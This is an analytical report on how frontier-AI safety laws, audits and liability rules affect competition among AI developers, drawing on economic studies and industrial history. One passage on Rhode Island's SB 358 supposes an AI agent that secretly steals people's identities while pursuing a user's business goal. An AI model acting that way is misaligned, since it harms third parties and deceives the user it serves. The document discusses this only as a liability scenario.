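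King thinks the computing threshold should be able to move down as well, because better algorithms may let a developer build an equally capable model with so much less computing that it falls below a fixed threshold. He would also let a model qualify by scoring high on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would put needless rules on fairly harmless models.

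King's amendment would also affect competition, whatever its merits for safety. It would extend the rules to a small company that matched the leaders with a tenth of the computing, the kind of rival they should fear most. A lawmaker could limit this effect by lowering the computing threshold while keeping the revenue and spending thresholds for audits. The small company would then have to report on its model and any serious incidents, but would not need to buy an audit until it had grown.

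### A growing company at the line

An exemption based on revenue creates a sudden cost for a company that outgrows it. A developer in Illinois with $499 million in revenue pays nothing for an audit, and one with $501 million pays the full $5 million. If the larger company keeps 30% of each extra dollar as profit, it needs almost $17 million in new revenue to cover the audit. A company could be tempted to stay just below $500 million.

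Most AI companies would be tempted to stay below the threshold only briefly. A developer whose sales were growing by 50% a year would add that extra $17 million to its annual revenue within about a month of reaching the threshold. A slow-growing developer might hesitate for longer, but it is less likely to become a serious rival to the leaders. Legislators could remove the jump in costs by phasing in the audit or subsidizing the first one.

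The federal deadlines could cause more trouble than the cost. Once the law had been in force for a year, a developer that newly qualified as large would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor to check its compliance. Because both are due on the same day, the auditor might at first have almost nothing to inspect. The bill also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, in either direction, and requires the auditor to have experience with frontier safety experts. Few organizations can meet those conditions today. If the largest developers had already booked them, a newcomer might have to pay much more than $5 million or miss the deadline.

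Customers might also ask exempt companies to comply. American law does not generally require SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm checks a company's security controls, but many small software companies buy one because larger customers will not sign a contract without it. A bank could similarly ask a small model developer for a framework and an audit simply because the leading developers had them.

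Such demands would make the legal exemption less valuable but not worthless, because an exempt company could still refuse one customer's request and sell to others. Customers would probably ask for a document that costs less to produce than the one the statute prescribes. They might have asked for something similar without any statute, since the leading developers published frameworks before SB 53 existed. The exemption would lose the most value if governments or insurers made a full audit a condition of doing business.

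### How the rules reach open-weight models

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, so Meta must issue the same report for an open model above the threshold as Anthropic must for a closed one. The duty to protect weights against theft covers only unreleased weights, so it does not prevent publication.

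The federal bill lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold a model through its own service for six months would have to produce another report if it then published the weights. The extra paperwork would be modest for a company that had already tested the model.

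The top federal tier could create a much larger obstacle for open models, likely through the bill's adequacy test and emergency power rather than the compliance audit. A licensed verifier might accept Meta's precautions for a closed model but object to an open one with the same abilities, because Meta cannot monitor or cut off the users of published weights. An emergency order could stop Meta from publishing a model but could not retrieve copies already in circulation, so officials would have a reason to act before release.

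Another clause in both SB 53 and the federal bill weakens developers' common defense of open models, which is that a release adds little danger if people can already find the same information elsewhere. This defense works only when the information comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's open model that already gave the same dangerous answer.

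The rules for companies that modify someone else's model are less clear. The federal bill counts the computing from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose Meta publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a startup adapts it with 10^22 more, about a twenty-thousandth of Meta's total. On a narrow reading, the startup counts only its own computing and has no obligations. On a broad reading, it must also count Meta's, which makes it a frontier developer that must publish reports and report incidents.

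The narrow reading seems better, because the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has itself trained, or started to train, a model with the required amount of computing. The European Commission addressed the same problem in its 2025 guidelines, which generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original computing. A similar sentence in the American laws would protect startups while barely reducing safety, as long as someone remained responsible for the original model.

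The uncertainty matters less for today's most popular open models. Thinking Machines and Cursor both built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to Moonshot's published figures, the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text and images. At the rule-of-thumb rate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, or about 6% of the American threshold. On either reading, then, neither company would become a frontier developer by adapting Kimi.

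Even on the broad reading, the startup would not need an audit until it met the revenue threshold and, under the federal bill, the spending threshold too. Its main difficulty would be assessing the risks of a model without having seen how the original developer trained it. Requiring the original developer to share its test results would make this easier.

### The Accenture contract

Anthropic and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity in ..." over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* also reports a commitment of at least $1 billion from each company. The American Conservative's claim of a $1 billion payment over five years does not match Anthropic's description, in which the money is Anthropic's expected investment in the field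 rather than a fee to Accenture.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is unclear how much of the $1 billion will reach Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers, and that Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once.

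The work goes far beyond the audits in the Illinois law. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to provoke models into misbehaving, test their safeguards, and assess whether they act as their developers intend. Its staff will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and question the people making decisions about it. Nobody has yet settled what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

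The fixed-cost argument would be much stronger if every developer had to match Anthropic's minimum investment of $1 billion over five years, because no small developer could pay it. That investment averages $200 million a year, forty times the assumed price of an audit. It equals about 0.3% of annual revenue for a company with $65 billion, 40% for one with $500 million, and 400% for one with $50 million.

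This is more an upper bound than a forecast. Some of the money will build tools and train specialists that other developers should be able to use later without paying for them again. A lawmaker could also limit the duty to the largest developers, as the federal bill does with its licensed verifiers. A company at the bottom of that tier would average about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year. Evaluation at Anthropic's rate would equal 12% of its revenue and 6% of its spending. That is a serious cost, but probably not enough to drive the company out of the market.

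Strict independence rules could raise the price of audits by excluding some evaluators. More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they inspect. Accenture might fail that test, since it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. If other large consulting firms have similar deals, barring them all would leave developers competing for a few small organizations, and the largest developers could outbid the rest.

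Pooled funding could prevent this, depending on how much each developer paid. An equal charge would burden the smallest developers most. A levy of 0.3% of revenue would collect $195 million a year from the developer with $65 billion in revenue, $1.5 million from the one with $500 million, and $150,000 from the one with $50 million. A large developer that wanted evaluation for safety could support such a levy, while one that wanted to burden its rivals would prefer that each company hire its own evaluator.

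## How liability falls on large and small developers

Liability works more like a levy on revenue, which burdens developers in proportion to their size, than like an audit fee. The damages a developer can expect to pay depend on how many people use its models, how often a use causes harm, how serious the harm is, and how often courts hold the developer responsible. Suppose one request in 100 million leads to a $1 million judgment. A developer whose models answer 100 billion requests a year should expect to pay $1 billion a year, while one whose models answer 100 million should expect to pay $1 million.

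Under liability, developers pay more when their models do more harm. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, considers this an advantage over detailed safety rules. Legislators must roughly agree on how dangerous AI is before they can decide how strict such rules should be, but they can rely on liability without settling that question. However, the payments stop growing once a developer has nothing left to pay.

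### The judgment-proof problem

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but victims cannot collect more than the company and its insurers have. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how being judgment-proof affects the care a company takes.

If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, a developer that could pay in full has an expected cost of $10 million a year. A developer with $100 million in assets has an expected cost of $100,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Its potential victims bear the other $9.9 million.

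Suppose a $2 million precaution would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 million in expected harm, so a court would consider a developer negligent for skipping it. The table shows how much the precaution would save developers of three sizes.

| Developer's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
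| $3 billion | $3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Under strict liability, only the richest developer saves more than the $2 million it spends on the precaution. Under negligence, the developer with $3 billion also takes the precaution, because reasonable care frees it from liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. The smallest developer skips the precaution under either standard.

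The richest developer's bill is larger, but it may be a smaller share of its assets. If that developer has $100 billion in assets, a $10 million bill is 0.01% of them, while a $100,000 bill is 0.1% of the smallest developer's $100 million. But the smallest developer's bill cannot exceed 0.1% of its assets, however terrible the accident, whereas a $5 million audit would cost it 5%. A developer with many more users would probably also have a greater chance of causing harm.

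Even the leading developers could not pay for the worst disasters. A developer can lose at most its entire market value, which for Anthropic was about $1.5 trillion when it went public. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Liability alone would therefore not make any developer take enough care to prevent an engineered epidemic on that scale.

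Shavell concluded that direct safety regulation could help when the parties causing harm lack the assets to pay for it, if regulators know which precautions to require. A developer could therefore sincerely prefer safety rules to liability for the largest catastrophes. Shavell's argument does not justify asking for protection from damages the developer could afford to pay.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

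If small companies can escape part of their liability, they should have an advantage in dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins looked for this effect in small companies' entry into American industries from 1967 to 1980. They focused on hazards that cause disease many years later, which give a company time to close or move its assets before anyone sues.

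In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman summarize Ringleb and Wiggins's finding that the rate at which small companies formed rose noticeably in more hazardous industries, compared with the trend in industry overall. They note that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the new companies were subsidiaries of larger ones. That matters because an independent newcomer competes with established companies, while a subsidiary may only help its parent avoid paying damages.

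A large company can also hand dangerous work to a small contractor. In 1973 Allied Chemical hired a company owned and run by two of its former employees to make the pesticide Kepone. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, recount that air emissions from the plant irritated the skin and eyes of workers at a nearby business and sometimes stopped traffic. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the contractor $3.8 million, but by then the contractor was worth only $32, and it never paid.

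Oil shippers reacted similarly when Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in 1990. Some prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures cited in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997). The law came near the end of that period, so it probably explains only part of the increase. The paper also shows, in a model, that liability by itself puts large companies at a disadvantage if size brings no advantages.

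In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. After accounting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe, although riskier production seemed to move to smaller companies. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they add that the number of small companies "has not necessarily grown" in response. Liability may therefore change which companies do dangerous work without bringing in many new ones.

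This evidence applies only partly to AI. A shipper can operate with one tanker, but training a frontier model takes a great deal of money. Even a startup that has raised $2 billion may be unable to pay a large judgment if it has spent most of the money on computing, because its main remaining asset would be a model that could lose its value after a disaster. Companies that adapt someone else's model need much less money and look more like the small firms in these studies.

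### AI liability law and insurance in 2026

American courts still apply mostly general tort law to harm from AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's suicide proceed against both Character.AI, a chatbot startup, and Google, which had licensed the startup's technology and hired its founders. When a small developer may be unable to pay, victims have a strong reason to look for a large company to sue as well.

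Section 230, a 1996 federal law that helped earlier internet companies, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the law may be less useful to AI companies because they contribute materially to what their models produce.

Weil helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill for cases in which an AI agent does something wrong that its user neither intended nor could have foreseen. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, they could instead show that the same conduct by a human would be a tort. The original developer would then pay if the user and any company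 that modified the model were innocent. This rule would benefit a startup that carefully built a product on someone else's model.

The European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI. It lets injured people claim compensation for defects without proving negligence, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

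The insurance available to AI developers is small compared with what they could owe. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while insurers that specialize in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers have a reason to estimate high because they sell the cover, but National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

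Insurers are also removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that exclude coverage for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers may use the clauses they file, but the count doesn't show how many customers' policies include them. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an AI insurance market so that more businesses will use the technology.

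### When liability favors large developers

A small developer may have to spend heavily on lawyers even when it wins. If defending a complicated lawsuit costs $10 million, that is about 0.015% of revenue for a company with revenue of $65 billion and 20% for one with $50 million. Damages may grow with a company's assets and how widely its products are used, but the cost of expert witnesses and years of document searches depends much more on the case than on the company's size.

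How courts judge negligence may also favor established companies. Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. He compares this to road accident cases, where courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether a lighter car would have been safer. If the leading developers' practices become the norm, a startup with different methods may find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

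Large developers also have an advantage when business customers ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if someone sues them for using the product. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. A startup can make the same promise, but it is worth much less if the startup could not pay. As insurers remove AI from customers' policies, more customers will probably want an indemnity from a company with plenty of money.

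The prospectus also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This kind of liability grows with how much material a developer copies, not how many customers it has. A startup that had copied the same books could owe just as much and would probably go bankrupt, while $1.5 billion is about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

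Small developers have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the example of a $10 billion accident, full cover would cost at least $10 million a year but save the developer with $100 million in assets only $100,000 in expected payments. A law requiring developers to carry insurance could exclude small ones entirely. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may keep companies with few assets out of an activity even when their work would be worthwhile.

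This effect would be severe in AI because nobody can buy billions of dollars in cover. If a law required $10 billion of insurance but let companies prove they could pay claims from their own assets, only the richest developers could comply. A company seeking market protection could therefore support liability if the law included such a requirement. The safety benefit is uncertain. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance encourages care when insurers can observe it and adjust their terms, but weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. Some insurers do test AI models before covering them.

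Legal uncertainty may deter investors from backing a startup, since one early judgment could wipe out their investment. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued against state liability rules, saying that differences among them would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil replied that the basic principles of negligence vary little among states, and that strict liability imposes no compliance requirements that could vary. This answers the concern about differing state rules, but investors still could not predict how much a jury would award for an injury.

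### How a liability shield reverses the effect

A liability shield is worth the payments it saves a developer, minus the cost of meeting its conditions. It saves a rich developer much more than a judgment-proof one, which could not have paid most of the damages anyway.

Suppose a law shields developers from liability for the $10 billion accident if they publish a safety plan that costs $50,000 to prepare. The rich developer gains $9.95 million a year, while the one with $100 million in assets gains $50,000. Both can afford the plan, but the shield removes nearly all of the rich developer's extra cost.

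If the condition is instead a $5 million certification, the rich developer still gains $5 million a year. The small one would lose $4.9 million by getting certified, so it stays unprotected. Its direct costs don't change, but customers and investors may now prefer its protected competitor. A liability shield that requires certification can therefore give rich developers a competitive advantage even when certification is voluntary.

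Both shields shift the cost of the $10 million in expected harm to victims, or to taxpayers if the government helps them. The $2 million precaution also no longer saves the developer money unless the plan or the certifier requires it, so a shield with weak conditions can make the product more dangerous.

Ball tries to avoid this with his heightened standard of care, and he would still allow claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws. A demanding certifier might require the $2 million precaution, and the exchange could then improve safety, especially at companies that liability barely deters. Small developers would still need an affordable certifier.

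In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that following federal rules should not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Developers would then still have a reason to take precautions that the rules do not require.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for an accident at an American nuclear reactor at $560 million. Private insurers had offered about $60 million in cover per reactor, much less than a serious accident could cost, and manufacturers were reluctant to build reactors without more protection. Under the act, operators bought the available insurance and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more.

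Congress later moved most of the cost to the industry. Operators of large reactors now contribute to a shared pool if an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the private insurance. The insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion in total. After an exceptionally serious accident, operators must also give up their main legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $70 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. No American accident has come close to the cap, so nobody knows how well the system would handle a much larger one.

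The cap helped new reactor builders as well as established ones, so it is better evidence that an industry wanted limited liability than that it wanted to exclude rivals. It also favored nuclear power over other sources of electricity. Shavell gives the example of a utility choosing between a nuclear and a coal plant. If the utility had to insure fully against the harm it might cause, it would choose nuclear only if the savings in production costs exceeded the extra expected accident losses. With a cap, it can ignore part of those losses.

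Some AI industry officials have called for a government backstop like the one for nuclear operators, according to Hindustan Times. The shortage of insurance makes the comparison reasonable, but nuclear operators had to accept much more than the safety-plan condition in SB 3444. They must get licenses, buy insurance, and help pay for one another's accidents. A legislator who offered AI developers a liability cap could ask for a guaranteed compensation fund in return. If developers contributed in proportion to revenue, the fund would not burden small developers more than large ones.

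### What a position on liability shows about motive

A wealthy developer takes on an expected cost when it supports liability without a cap or a shield. A company that wants weak rules would rarely support such liability. A company that wants market protection would usually not support it either, because rivals too poor to pay damages would escape much of the cost. It might do so if the bill also required insurance or assets that those rivals lacked. A company that wants safety has a better reason to accept liability, since it expects to prevent harm and wants careless competitors to pay for the harm they cause.

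A company might support a disclosure bill because it wants safety, market protection, or weak rules, so its position on liability is better evidence of its motive. Suppose a legislator considers the three motives equally likely and thinks a company would support full liability 40% of the time if it wanted safety, 10% if it wanted market protection, and 5% if it wanted weak rules. Support for full liability then raises the chance that the company sincerely wants safety from 33% to about 73%. Opposition lowers it only to about 24%, because many companies that sincerely want safety would also oppose full liability. They might distrust juries, for example, or think that liability for modified open models would amount to a ban.

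A developer's silence on liability is even weaker evidence. An essay about slowing development could leave out product liability for many reasons, but Townhall's column treated its omission from Amodei's September essay as a sign of regulatory capture. Sellers (2026) wrote on November 30, in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, that Anthropic's position on liability might matter most to insurers, so it would be wrong to assume from the September essay that the company had no position. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic stayed silent while legislators were drafting a liability clause.

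A company can also support liability that falls mainly on someone else. Anthropic preferred SB 3261, an Illinois bill on harm to children that would probably have cost OpenAI more, because ChatGPT has a much larger consumer audience and Anthropic does not allow users under 18. Support for that bill is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than support for liability over cyberattacks by AI agents, because Anthropic's own models could cause large losses through such attacks.

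## What earlier regulation did to competition in other industries

SB 53, the oldest of the state laws on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026, too recently to measure how it has affected competition. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that safety rules could entrench the leading companies. Older rules on privacy, finance, food and tobacco offer some evidence about who asks for regulation and who gains from it.

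### Which companies lobby for stricter rules

American companies must file public reports on their lobbying of the federal government. The reports name the bills or issues and sometimes reveal which side the company took. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, started with 2.3 million of these reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept 127,850 that dealt with relevant rules and came from companies with public accounts. They read 3,086 of those and used them to train a program that sorted the rest into support, opposition and unclear. Searching for the word "support" would have misclassified some reports, because a company that supports a resolution to overturn an environmental rule opposes the rule.

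Larger companies were more likely to support stricter rules, especially in industries dominated by a few companies. Companies with a lot of physical equipment or debt were more likely to oppose the rules, probably because adapting would be harder for them.

Macedoni and Weinberger's explanation depends on small companies closing. Suppose one large company earns $140 million a year before fixed costs, and ten small ones each earn $6 million before fixed costs of $5 million. A new rule adds $2 million to every company's fixed costs, so each small company now loses $1 million a year. If five of them close and their customers move to the remaining companies in proportion to size, each remaining small company earns about $7.1 million before fixed costs and just covers them. The large company earns about $165 million, which is $25 million more than before, while the rule costs it $2 million. If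 the rule exempts small companies, none of them closes and the large company is $2 million worse off.

How much a company's size affects its support for stricter rules is very uncertain. In the 2024 version of Macedoni and Weinberger's study, a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support a stricter rule, after adjusting for industry, year and issue. In a later article about the research, they report a difference of 12 percentage points between companies at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sales, holding capital constant. No realistic gap in sales could explain such different estimates, so the result must depend heavily on how they classify the reports and which characteristics they hold constant.

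The classification is a weak point. In the 2024 version, the program labeled about 97% of the reports with a clear position as supportive, but the figure was about 79% among those that Macedoni and Weinberger read themselves. The program may have missed much of the opposition, which would distort the result if large and small companies word their reports differently. For the later version, they checked another sample by hand and found no systematic bias. The rules they studied also include intellectual property protection and remedies against unfairly priced imports, so some of the support is for rules that benefit the company, as when a drug company asks for stronger patents.

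Macedoni and Weinberger tested three other explanations: that large companies lobby to shape the rules, want to advertise their quality, or want a good reputation. The link between company size and support remained after they accounted for lobbying expenditure, research spending and ratings of social responsibility. None of these measures would show whether an executive supported a rule because it would prevent harm.

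Responses to European consultations on corporate sustainability reporting show a similar pattern. Large companies were more supportive, as were accountancies and consultancies, which can sell help with the reports. So it is fairly ordinary for a large company to back a rule that costs it money, and an AI developer can do so without being unusually public-spirited or cunning. But size does not explain the differences among the developers. Anthropic, which is much smaller than Google and Meta, was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.

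### Privacy law and the suppliers that websites kept

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law restricts how companies collect and share personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. They used software to record which outside suppliers each site used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and other services, and browsed through a French connection so that the sites would treat them as Europeans.

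A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%. Economists commonly measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. Ten equal companies would score 0.10, and a 17% increase would raise that to 0.117, still far below a monopoly's score of 1. Google and Facebook gained share because sites that cut suppliers tended to keep the biggest ones.

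Overall, both measures had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, but concentration in advertising, which rose by 25.3% in the first week, was still 6.3% above its earlier level. The first week gives the more reliable comparison, because websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law and would probably have continued without it. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to small suppliers because competition recovered, or because they noticed that nobody was enforcing the law.

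This evidence applies to AI only if customers react the same way. Under the GDPR, a website that shared data with a careless supplier could be fined itself, which gave it a reason to prefer well-known suppliers. SB 53 places its duties on the developer, so a bank that buys a small developer's model takes on no new duty under it. A law that held customers responsible for a developer's compliance would be much more like the GDPR.

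### Apps that developers never launched

The GDPR also seems to have discouraged new products. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

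Most of the apps that left the market were unpopular, but some of the apps that were never released would have succeeded. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns and can drop it if compliance would cost more, but someone considering a new app has to guess. Developers abandon new apps when the expected revenue no longer covers the higher cost, and some of those apps would have done much better than expected. The number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers got from apps would eventually fall by about a third. This estimate comes from an economic model and excludes the value of better privacy.

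The law applied to any app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues had no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Google also introduced stricter technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may account for some of the drop.

The percentages are a poor forecast for frontier AI. A small legal bill can easily make an app unprofitable if one person wrote it in a few weeks, but a company that can afford to train a model above the computing threshold will hardly notice the same bill. The GDPR also reduced many apps' advertising revenue, which a disclosure rule doesn't do to AI developers. The point about unpredictable success does apply to AI. If a badly designed law discouraged ten small AI developers, any one of them might have become the next important competitor.

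### Companies that stay below a threshold

Many American rules for publicly traded companies apply only to those whose public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, is above a threshold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used these thresholds to estimate what disclosure and governance rules cost. If a rule is expensive, some companies will keep their float just below its threshold, a behavior economists call bunching.

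Suppose earlier years suggest that 100 companies should have a public float just below $75 million and 100 just above. If 120 are below the line and 80 above, about 20 have probably limited their float to avoid the rule. They might do this by borrowing money instead of issuing shares. A company would give up the benefits of growing only if the rule would cost it more, so researchers can estimate the rule's cost from how much growth companies give up.

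Ewens and colleagues found that companies clustered significantly just below several regulatory thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. They estimated the total cost of the rules at 4.1% of the market value of the median public company, which would be about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. The costs discouraged private companies from going public more than they drove public companies off the stock market, but they explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

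Bunching can also fade. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting, companies bunched modestly below a $75 million threshold before 2010, but hardly at all from 2010 to 2015.

The 4.1% figure doesn't fit AI developers. Applied to Anthropic's value when it went public, it would come to more than $60 billion, which is more than any plausible set of audits could cost. The method may be more useful than the number. Legislators who want to know whether the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws holds companies back can look for developers that stop growing just below it, although there may be too few developers near the threshold to tell.

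Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) used bunching, the clustering of banks around regulatory thresholds, to estimate the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The cost was substantial but significantly lower than the banks had reported. AI developers that oppose an audit have the same reason to exaggerate its cost, and those that support one may understate it.

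### Why mid-sized companies can pay the most

A fixed compliance cost should take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's, but small companies are often exempt. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the net effect across American industry from 2002 to 2014. They used detailed records of the jobs at each workplace and descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate the share of a company's wage bill spent on compliance work. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined that work.

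Mid-sized companies spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. For companies with around 500 employees, that share was about 47% higher than for the smallest companies, as Trebbi and Zhang report in the published version. It was also about 18% higher than for large companies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. If the smallest companies' share is set at 100, the mid-sized companies' share is about 147 and the large companies' share is about 125. Large companies therefore have an advantage over mid-sized ones but not over the smallest.

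Trebbi and colleagues suggest three influences on this pattern. Fixed costs become easier to bear as a company grows, which helps the largest companies. Exemptions and lighter duties protect the smallest. Regulators may also enforce the rules differently against companies of different sizes. The measure leaves out work bought from outside lawyers and accountants, but Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing.

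This finding probably applies to AI better than the others do, because the AI laws also combine fixed costs with exemptions. It suggests that critics should worry less about startups than about developers just above a threshold, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders. The size of the effect may differ, since frontier developers spend far more on computing than on wages, and the cost of an outside audit would not appear in their wage bills.

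### Regulation that did not hurt small companies

Randy Becker, Carl Pasurka and Ronald Shadbegian studied whether American environmental rules put small businesses at a disadvantage. In 2013 they reported that larger factories, and factories owned by larger companies, spent more on pollution control relative to their output. This may be because regulators demanded more from the biggest polluters. If so, the result depends on enforcement, and an AI regulator that concentrated on the most capable models could have a similar effect.

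Economists disagree about whether regulation in general reduces the number of startups. In 2017, James Bailey and Diana Thomas found fewer new companies in industries subject to more federal restrictions. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used similar data in 2018 and concluded that regulation did not explain the long decline in American business formation. Both findings can be right, since regulation might discourage some startups without causing most of the decline. Neither study separates disclosure rules from bans, licenses or price controls, so they provide little evidence about SB 53.

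A public standard can also help little-known companies. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that without grades, chain restaurants tended to be cleaner than independent ones, because one dirty branch can damage the whole chain's reputation. They also found that the grades substantially improved hygiene. An independent restaurant with an A in the window could show new customers it was clean even if they had never heard of it.

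More direct evidence about newcomers comes from eBay, the online marketplace, which in 2009 replaced its badge for good sellers with one that was harder to earn. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that more new sellers then entered the kinds of market where more sellers had lost the badge. The newcomers included more very good and more very bad sellers than before. The good ones probably came because the badge was now worth more, and the bad ones because fewer of their competitors had it.

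AI audits could work in the same way if small developers could afford them and customers trusted the results. A bank that now buys from Anthropic because it knows the name might consider a startup with a good independent report. Under the state laws, though, most of this benefit would depend on small developers volunteering for audits, since Illinois exempts them. Customers would also learn much less from a compliance audit than from a hygiene grade.

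### The meat inspection law of 1906

Critics of industry-backed regulation often cite American meatpackers. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about filthy conditions in Chicago's packinghouses. Investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of what Sinclair described, and meat sales fell at home and abroad. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed federal inspection of meat sold across state lines or exported, with packers paying a fee for each animal.

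The large packers said they favored inspection but fought the fee and a requirement to date canned meat. Congress dropped both, and the law Roosevelt signed on June 30 provided $3 million a year from the Treasury for inspection.

Historians disagree about what the packers wanted. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Gabriel Kolko argued that the large packers welcomed regulation, particularly when it mainly affected their many small competitors. They also needed foreign governments to trust American meat, and a federal stamp would encourage that trust. In *Pure Food* (1989), James Harvey Young gave more weight to public outrage and to Roosevelt. In his account, the packers accepted a law they had resisted once their sales had collapsed and they needed to regain the public's confidence.

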